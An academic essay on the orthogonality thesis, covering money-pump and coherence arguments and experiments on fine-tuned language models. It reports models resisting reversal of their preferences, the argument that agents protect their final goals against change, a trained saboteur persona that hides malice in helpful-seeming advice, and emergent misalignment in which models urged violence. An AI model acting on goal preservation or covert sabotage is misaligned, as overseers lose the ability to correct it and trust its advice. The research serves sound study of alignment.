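A goal can have the same effect without being about intelligence. Bostrom describes the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that wanted only to stay attached to a rock might do the same if thinking used up energy it needed for holding on. Bostrom's general point is that an agent may prefer to be less intelligent when the drawbacks of intelligence outweigh its benefits, for example because reliable experts can advise it. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have some quite ordinary goals that it could not keep while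 remaining highly intelligent.

### Goals about the agent's own intelligence

In Armstrong's mathematical example, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent agent it could become. A Gödel statement for a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic is a true statement that those axioms cannot prove. It is roughly "these axioms do not prove this statement".

Suppose an agent at level 1 can prove exactly what follows from one set of axioms, and at each higher level it has a stronger set, from which it can prove everything it could before and more. At level 1, it wants to prove the Gödel statement for level 2. It couldn't prove that statement even with the level 2 axioms, so it can't with the weaker level 1 axioms. If the agent improves itself to level 2, its goal becomes proving the Gödel statement for level 3, which it can't prove either.

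An agent at any level of intelligence could apparently want to prove the Gödel statement for its own level, and fail. But that description refers to a different statement whenever the agent improves, so there is no single goal to combine with every level, which is a problem for the orthogonality thesis. If the agent instead always wanted to prove the Gödel statement for level 2, it might succeed at level 3, but its goal would no longer be about its own intelligence.

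Armstrong excludes every goal that refers intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He doesn't need to exclude them all, since an agent that wanted to be as intelligent as possible could keep that goal as it improved.

### Goals of believing something false

Bostrom mentions agents whose final goals involve being ignorant of certain facts. In standard models of choice, information never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. But he points out that these models assume knowledge matters only as a means to other goals. An agent that wants to believe something false has a harder task than one that wants to be ignorant, because it has to produce a belief rather than just avoid one.

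Suppose an agent's only final goal is to be certain that its maker is alive. She is dead, and the agent thinks the probability that she is alive is 0.2. It could phone her house, where she would answer half the time if she were alive. By its estimate, there is a 0.1 chance that it will hear her voice and become certain, and a 0.9 chance that it will hear nothing and lower its probability that she is alive to 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Its average probability after the call is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, which is what it was before. The same holds for any honest investigation by an agent that follows Bayes' rule, so the agent can't expect one to make it more confident that she is alive.

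It has to corrupt its own evidence instead. It could hire an actress to answer the phone, but her voice would prove nothing as long as the agent remembered hiring her. So it would also have to erase that memory and arrange never to see the grave or meet anyone who might offer condolences. To do this well, it must first predict everything that could reveal the truth and then give up its ability to make those predictions.

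The damage depends on how closely the false belief is connected to the agent's other beliefs. An agent that falsely believed its maker was alive might plan badly only in matters involving her. An agent that had made itself believe that the Earth is flat would have to misunderstand satellites, time zones and ships that disappear over the horizon, so its plans would often fail. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain, so the first agent could be superintelligent, but the second probably could not.

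### Goals that rest on a mistake

In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. An agent whose final goal was to bottle as much phlogiston as possible might have pursued that goal until it learned that burning takes in oxygen instead.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) asks what we should do if someone commissioned us to pursue a goal phrased in such terms. We could understand the goal as the people who set it did, in which case no one can achieve it. Or we could understand it as they would have if they had known what we know, in which case we have to guess what they would have wanted. He compares this to the long debate over how to interpret a political constitution.

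The agent faces the same choice about its own goal, and it may settle on a new one, as in other cases where an agent has to carry a goal over to new beliefs about what exists. If it keeps the old goal and becomes certain that there is no phlogiston, it will have no reason to do anything, like the machine that wanted a continuous lump of marble. Hume's man who stops longing for a fruit can look for another fruit, because he wanted the first one for its taste, but the phlogiston collector has no further goal to pursue instead.

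Agents can nevertheless keep some goals that they could never achieve. Armstrong gives the example of disproving modus ponens within classical logic, which he calls a perfectly fine goal. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". The agent would soon realise that disproving it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. It would know that success means proving both a statement and its denial, and it could keep looking for such a proof forever. Yudkowsky's version of the thesis excludes this goal as intractable, whereas Armstrong requires only that the agent understand the goal and try to achieve it. However, if the agent became completely certain that it would fail, it would be in the same position as the phlogiston collector.

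### Preferences that go round in a circle

Sometimes the problem is how an agent's preferences fit together. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone in 1955 choosing between three academic jobs:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he gains prestige for a small loss of pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. A corrupt dean notices this and offers to change his contract for a fee of, say, $1.

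| Offer | Contract he then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | $0 |
| C in place of A | C | $1 |
| B in place of C | B | $2 |
| A in place of B | A | $3 |

He accepts each offer because he prefers the new contract, and ends up with his original contract and $3 less. After a hundred rounds he has lost $300.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that the fee could be too high. Payments of arbitrarily low value may not exist, so someone might prefer A to B but not by enough to pay the smallest possible fee. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and that there is always a small enough fee to charge.

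A better reply is that the professor can think ahead. Suppose he knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop as soon as he refuses one. If he ever held B, he would pay to get A back. So when the dean offers him B, he is choosing between keeping C at a total cost of $1 and ending up with A at a total cost of $3. He keeps C, because he prefers it to A and it costs him less.

Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to leave the professor alone with A for $1. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for nothing, and if he refuses that, C for nothing. The professor reasons backwards. He would accept C at the last offer, since he prefers it to A. So the second offer would be a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with $1 less and B, and he pays the dollar. He could have kept A for free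 by refusing every offer, but he knows he would accept B at the second.

### Do capable agents have to maximise expected utility?

Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence have often drawn a much broader conclusion, that any sufficiently advanced agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility, because other agents would be open to exploitation. They cite mathematical results, the best known of which is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

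- **Completeness:** for any two options, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks Y between X and Z, it prefers some gambles between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to others.

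In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that the theorem does not mention exploitation. Only arguments like the one about the dean connect the conditions to exploitation, and those arguments need further assumptions.

Thornley doubts one of these assumptions, completeness. Suppose an agent cannot compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would not make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent were indifferent between the two, so its preferences are incomplete. A trader might get the agent to exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a dollar less. But nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make the second exchange. It can follow the policy of never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy answers every argument of this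 kind for completeness, and that an agent with transitive preferences and foresight can follow it without ever having to act against its preferences.

Gustafsson thinks that options an agent has already turned down are sunk costs and should not affect its later choices. He concludes that the agent made its mistake in the first exchange. But he asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how advanced agents will behave, and an engineer could build an agent that followed the policy whether or not the policy was ideally rational. Gustafsson also concedes that for continuity he has only something close to an argument of this kind. Bostrom doesn't expect every intelligent agent to remove every inconsistency. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, or never bets, fixing them may not be worth the effort.

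Even if all four conditions were compulsory, they would restrict how preferences fit together, not what they are about. With three options and a definite preference between each pair, there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns, two of which are circular. With ten options, there are about 35 trillion patterns, and only 3.6 million of them contain no circle. A ban on circular preferences can therefore exclude almost every pattern, but each of the ten options is still the favourite in a tenth of the patterns that remain. An agent that always prefers more counted sand to less has no circular preferences.

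This separation between structure and content, however, depends on how we describe the options. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward and simply staying at home are different outcomes, these preferences do not form a circle. But if we could always distinguish outcomes in this way, no series of choices would count as irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. To apply this rule, we have to know which differences it is rational to care about, and that is a question about content. A Humean who allows people to care about any difference may have to accept that the argument excludes very little.

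### Why an agent would protect its goal

Suppose a sand-counter expects to count a trillion grains if it keeps its goal, but only a billion if it starts wanting to count shells tomorrow. Like Häggström's paperclip maker, it will judge the change by its present goal and avoid it. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity", and thinks almost any agent with goals for the future has a reason of this kind to prevent changes to its final goals. For software, he thinks, preserving final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If a sand-counter could replace itself with two faster copies that also wanted to count sand, it would lose nothing it cared about by deleting itself.

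In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take a necessary means to any goal it has. One reply, in an online discussion of the paper, is that artificial agents will plausibly judge the whole future by their current values, roughly as people do. Such an agent, if its goal were to count grains of sand, would treat the grains left uncounted as a reason not to change its goal. So the paper's argument seems most relevant to goals that drift without the agent deciding to change them.

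Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

**Social signalling.** Suppose a sand-counter can count 1 million grains by itself, 3 million if it borrows a barge and returns it, and 4 million if it borrows the barge and keeps it. If the owner can inspect its goals, he will see that it would keep the barge, so he won't lend it. The sand-counter therefore does better by adopting a second final goal of keeping its promises and letting the owner see that it has this goal.

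Social preferences may also give an agent reason to change its goals, because other agents may care what those goals are. In Häggström's story, a powerful AI orders the paperclip maker to care about ecosystems. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to frustrate others' wishes.

**Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may want to become the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion, for example.

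**Storage.** An agent may do better to delete part of its goal if that part almost never makes a difference. Suppose an agent wants to count grains of sand, and a clause about sand on distant planets has one chance in a million of adding a million grains to its count. The clause is then worth one grain on average. If the agent could count ten grains with the resources used to store the clause, it should delete the clause.

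Humans seem much more relaxed about changes to their final goals. Bostrom suggests that this is often because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and only their beliefs about them change. But he thinks some of the changes are real. A woman who decides to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even though she doesn't particularly like children now.

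Signalling could affect goals far more than the example of the barge suggests. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced artificial agent might change its goals to become better at bargaining, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. They see a conflict with the orthogonality thesis because the agent's intelligence would influence these changes. They think that in highly competitive environments, such agents might end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on other agents. This could make orthogonality false for stable goals among rivals that can partly observe one another's goals. But an agent without rivals would not have this reason to change its goals, and even among rivals, the sand-counter with the barge could keep its original goal and add another.

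### An agent that chooses its own goals

Totschnig thinks this picture of agents protecting their goals is mistaken. The reasoning behind it, which he calls the "finality argument", is that an agent judges every act by its final goal, so it will never choose to change that goal. One objection is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, but he grants that his opponents can plausibly reply that human minds are too messy to have a single final goal. His own objection is that both the meaning and the validity of an agent's goal depend on how the agent understands the world.

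To argue that a goal's meaning can change, Totschnig uses a question from Steve Petersen. If a machine had turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips, would the new objects still be paperclips, with nothing left to clip and nobody to clip it? Petersen suggested that the makers might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on theories too. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so if their theories turned out to be confused, a goal stated in metres would need reinterpreting. This is a good reason to expect some change in what a goal means, but a machine can reconsider what counts as a paperclip without asking whether paperclips are worth making.

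Totschnig regards his argument about validity as decisive. He argues that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some further value. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He claims this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maker, but also that we can't hope for a superhuman servant that stays under our control.

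A Humean will deny that every goal needs a further value behind it, since an agent could then have no final goals. An agent might know that people justify their goals by appealing to values and still not think that its own goal needed justification. And if values come from an agent's own will, a sand-counter that examines its will and finds only a wish to count sand has found all the support its goal could have. Totschnig aims to show that an artificial agent *can* choose its own goals. That is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some other agent keeps the goal it was built with.

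### What Armstrong's restriction keeps

Armstrong replaces the literal thesis with a narrower one, "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. For agents that people could build, he defends the still weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little. He thinks even this weaker claim has nearly all the practical implications of the original thesis.

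The restricted thesis keeps almost everything interesting about the original if it is a claim about the goals that intelligent agents can have at a given moment. It still covers counting sand, making paperclips and calculating pi. It would need more exceptions as a claim about stable goals, because Armstrong's conditions allow for the agent on the rock, the phlogiston collector and the believer in a flat Earth, none of which could keep both its goal and its intelligence. An agent among watchful rivals might also have to give up goals it could otherwise keep. But Armstrong's two conditions concern how long a goal takes to describe and whether it refers to the agent's own intelligence, so an agent that wanted to torture people could satisfy them as easily as one that wanted to help.

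## What experiments on trained AI models add

Armstrong's conditions allow for a highly intelligent agent that wants to torture people, but they don't cover what happens when engineers try to train one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide some evidence. A developer first trains a model to predict text and can then "fine-tune" it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If a model's abilities and apparent values were separate parts, fine-tuning could change one without changing the other. Some researchers have taught models a narrow task and looked for changes in their wider behavior, and others have changed a model's character and tested its abilities.

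### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment" and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

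The effect is evidence about which combinations of skills and apparent values are likely. It fits Taylor's view that learning one thing can change what an agent seems to care about. But it doesn't rule out a model that writes insecure code and is harmless in every other way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led by Soligo argues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same team has investigated ways to avoid the broad change during fine-tuning by adding a penalty for shifts in the probabilities a model gives to its answers.

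Without such a penalty, the narrow result seems hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to see whether training would lead to a different solution. They found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Ordinary training may therefore steer models away from a combination that is still possible.

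Li and colleagues doubt that these models acquire anything like a new character. They collected 822 questions that someone could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each question was to the training examples. The further a question was from the examples, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own scores for a sample of 200.

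They also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content the same. One example falsely tells a user that taking up exercise immediately disqualifies him from donating blood, and the new version puts the same false rule in computer code. Changing the format in either direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. It is hard to see why format would matter so much if fine-tuning had given the models a general wish to do harm.

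### How much the effect varies

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight openly released models on 13 datasets. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the training subject. Their score is the increase in the rate of bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that went from misbehaving in 20% of its answers to 60% would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

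The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, scored 0.306. Two Gemma 3 models scored 0.217 and 0.220, although one is three times the size of the other. When the researchers fine-tuned models on harmless answers to the same training questions, the scores were close to zero, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the change.

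The extreme scores call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because it left much of that model's unusual network unchanged. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

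Even the original result depends on the test. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from Betley's study, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger set of questions. A model can therefore pass a short test of its values even though fine-tuning has changed its conduct. The link between what a model is taught and its broader conduct varies between models, and a correlation produced by one training method cannot show that any combination of beliefs and goals is impossible.

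### A malicious character with the same abilities

Experimenters can support the claim that ability and odd values can coexist by deliberately changing a model's apparent values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave each of three small models 11 different characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one, and a saboteur that hid its malice in seemingly helpful advice.

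For each character, researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote reflections on its new character, held conversations with itself, and was trained on both.

To measure the results, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge which trait it had adopted. They used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits. Before the training, the average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44. Afterwards, it was 0.87 between models trained to have the same character. The training therefore strongly influenced which traits the models favoured, whatever their starting point.

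The researchers report little or no effect on scores in common tests of general ability. This is direct evidence that a model can have a hostile or a kind manner with roughly the same skills, and it counts against the idea that this kind of competence depends on good values. But these were small models, far from the intelligence that interests Bostrom, and the tests did not measure the ability to carry out long plans. Even a more capable model trained to sabotage would show only that one unusual combination of ability and goal is possible, and the orthogonality thesis also covers many goals that no one has tried to train.

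### Whether models' choices fit together

Other experiments test whether a model's preferences are coherent, meaning that they fit together as those of an agent that maximises expected utility would. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

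They then looked for a single set of values that would predict each model's choices. Each outcome has an average value and some random variation around it. If one outcome averages 1 and another averages 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the difference between them has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

This description became more accurate as models became more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The more capable models also valued gambles at closer to the average value of their outcomes.

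These results suggest that capable models become more coherent, at least under current training, but they do not suggest that every capable agent must become more coherent. Coherence also did not make the models' values sensible. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its makers presumably did not intend.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the similarity comes from how developers train models and is not evidence that intelligence leads all agents to the same goals.

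Critics have questioned whether the preferences belong to the model or depend on how the questions are asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers to questionnaires changed with the language, question order or answer format. It also reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found survived translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, capitalisation and labels, so the effects of rewording alone are not enough to dismiss their result.

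A stronger criticism comes from changing the outcomes themselves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model has stable values, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same. A model that chose the fourth version in 50% of trials and the fifth in 48% would fail this test.

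On average, the models passed 59.5% of these tests, though they identified the better of two versions about 97% of the time. Across three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, performance did not improve steadily with size, but all three models did better when they could reason before answering.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Tests passed without reasoning | Tests passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
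| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

One small dip counts as a failure on this test, even though the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction and closely fitted a curve that never dips. But a model that ignored the differences between versions and always chose the same way would pass. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, at about 80%, changed its choices notably little from one version to the next. Small models may also pick up habits from the larger models used to train them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. It remains open whether coherence rises with capability, and the evidence for a simple upward trend is weaker than it seemed in 2025.

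### Whether the values last

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about agents protecting their goals. But the models were only choosing between descriptions, and the researchers say the results do not show that current models actively resist such changes.

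In practice, further training can easily change a model's conduct. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the second round made the model misbehave again. The difference in length had made the safe training look like it had lastingly changed the model's values.

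Other evidence comes from agents that receive a goal in their written instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated how such goals drift when agents work for a time on instrumental goals. The longer the agents did this, the further the goal they stated at the end had moved from the one in their instructions. This is a kind of instability, but an instruction is more like an order from an employer than a final goal. None of these results shows whether an agent would keep a final goal through its own learning and reflection, as orthogonality for stable goals requires.

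### Why trained conduct may not be a final goal

These experiments all measure what models write or choose, but someone can rank outcomes without wanting to bring any of them about. A guest may say she would rather her host's team won than lost, yet not care enough to watch the match. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences work like desires.

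They found coherent rankings in seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

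The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result in 76.8% of cases when the instructions urged the models to make an effort. The work got worse when success would have funded something harmful, so the models did not always ignore what the sponsor would do. However, many of the preferences were between good outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A person might prefer one and still write an equally good essay for either. The models may also have had no reason to believe that the sponsor existed.

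Choices with consequences may be a better guide. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state. But an agent's failure to pursue a goal is still weak evidence that it lacks that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most models do not fully use their abilities even when pursuing goals they are given. For example, most could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one.

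Fine-tuned models raise the opposite difficulty, because what looks like the pursuit of a goal may have another explanation. A model trained on bad medical advice might want people to come to harm, or it might only have learned to write answers like its training examples. Either would produce the same bad advice about donating blood, but they should lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar questions. A model that wanted to harm people should take any opportunity it recognised, while one that had learned a way of answering should misbehave mainly on questions like those in its training. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on 822 questions that all offered an opportunity to do harm, and the models took it less often as the questions became less like the training examples. Attributing a goal of harming people to these models therefore does badly on Dennett's test of predictive success.
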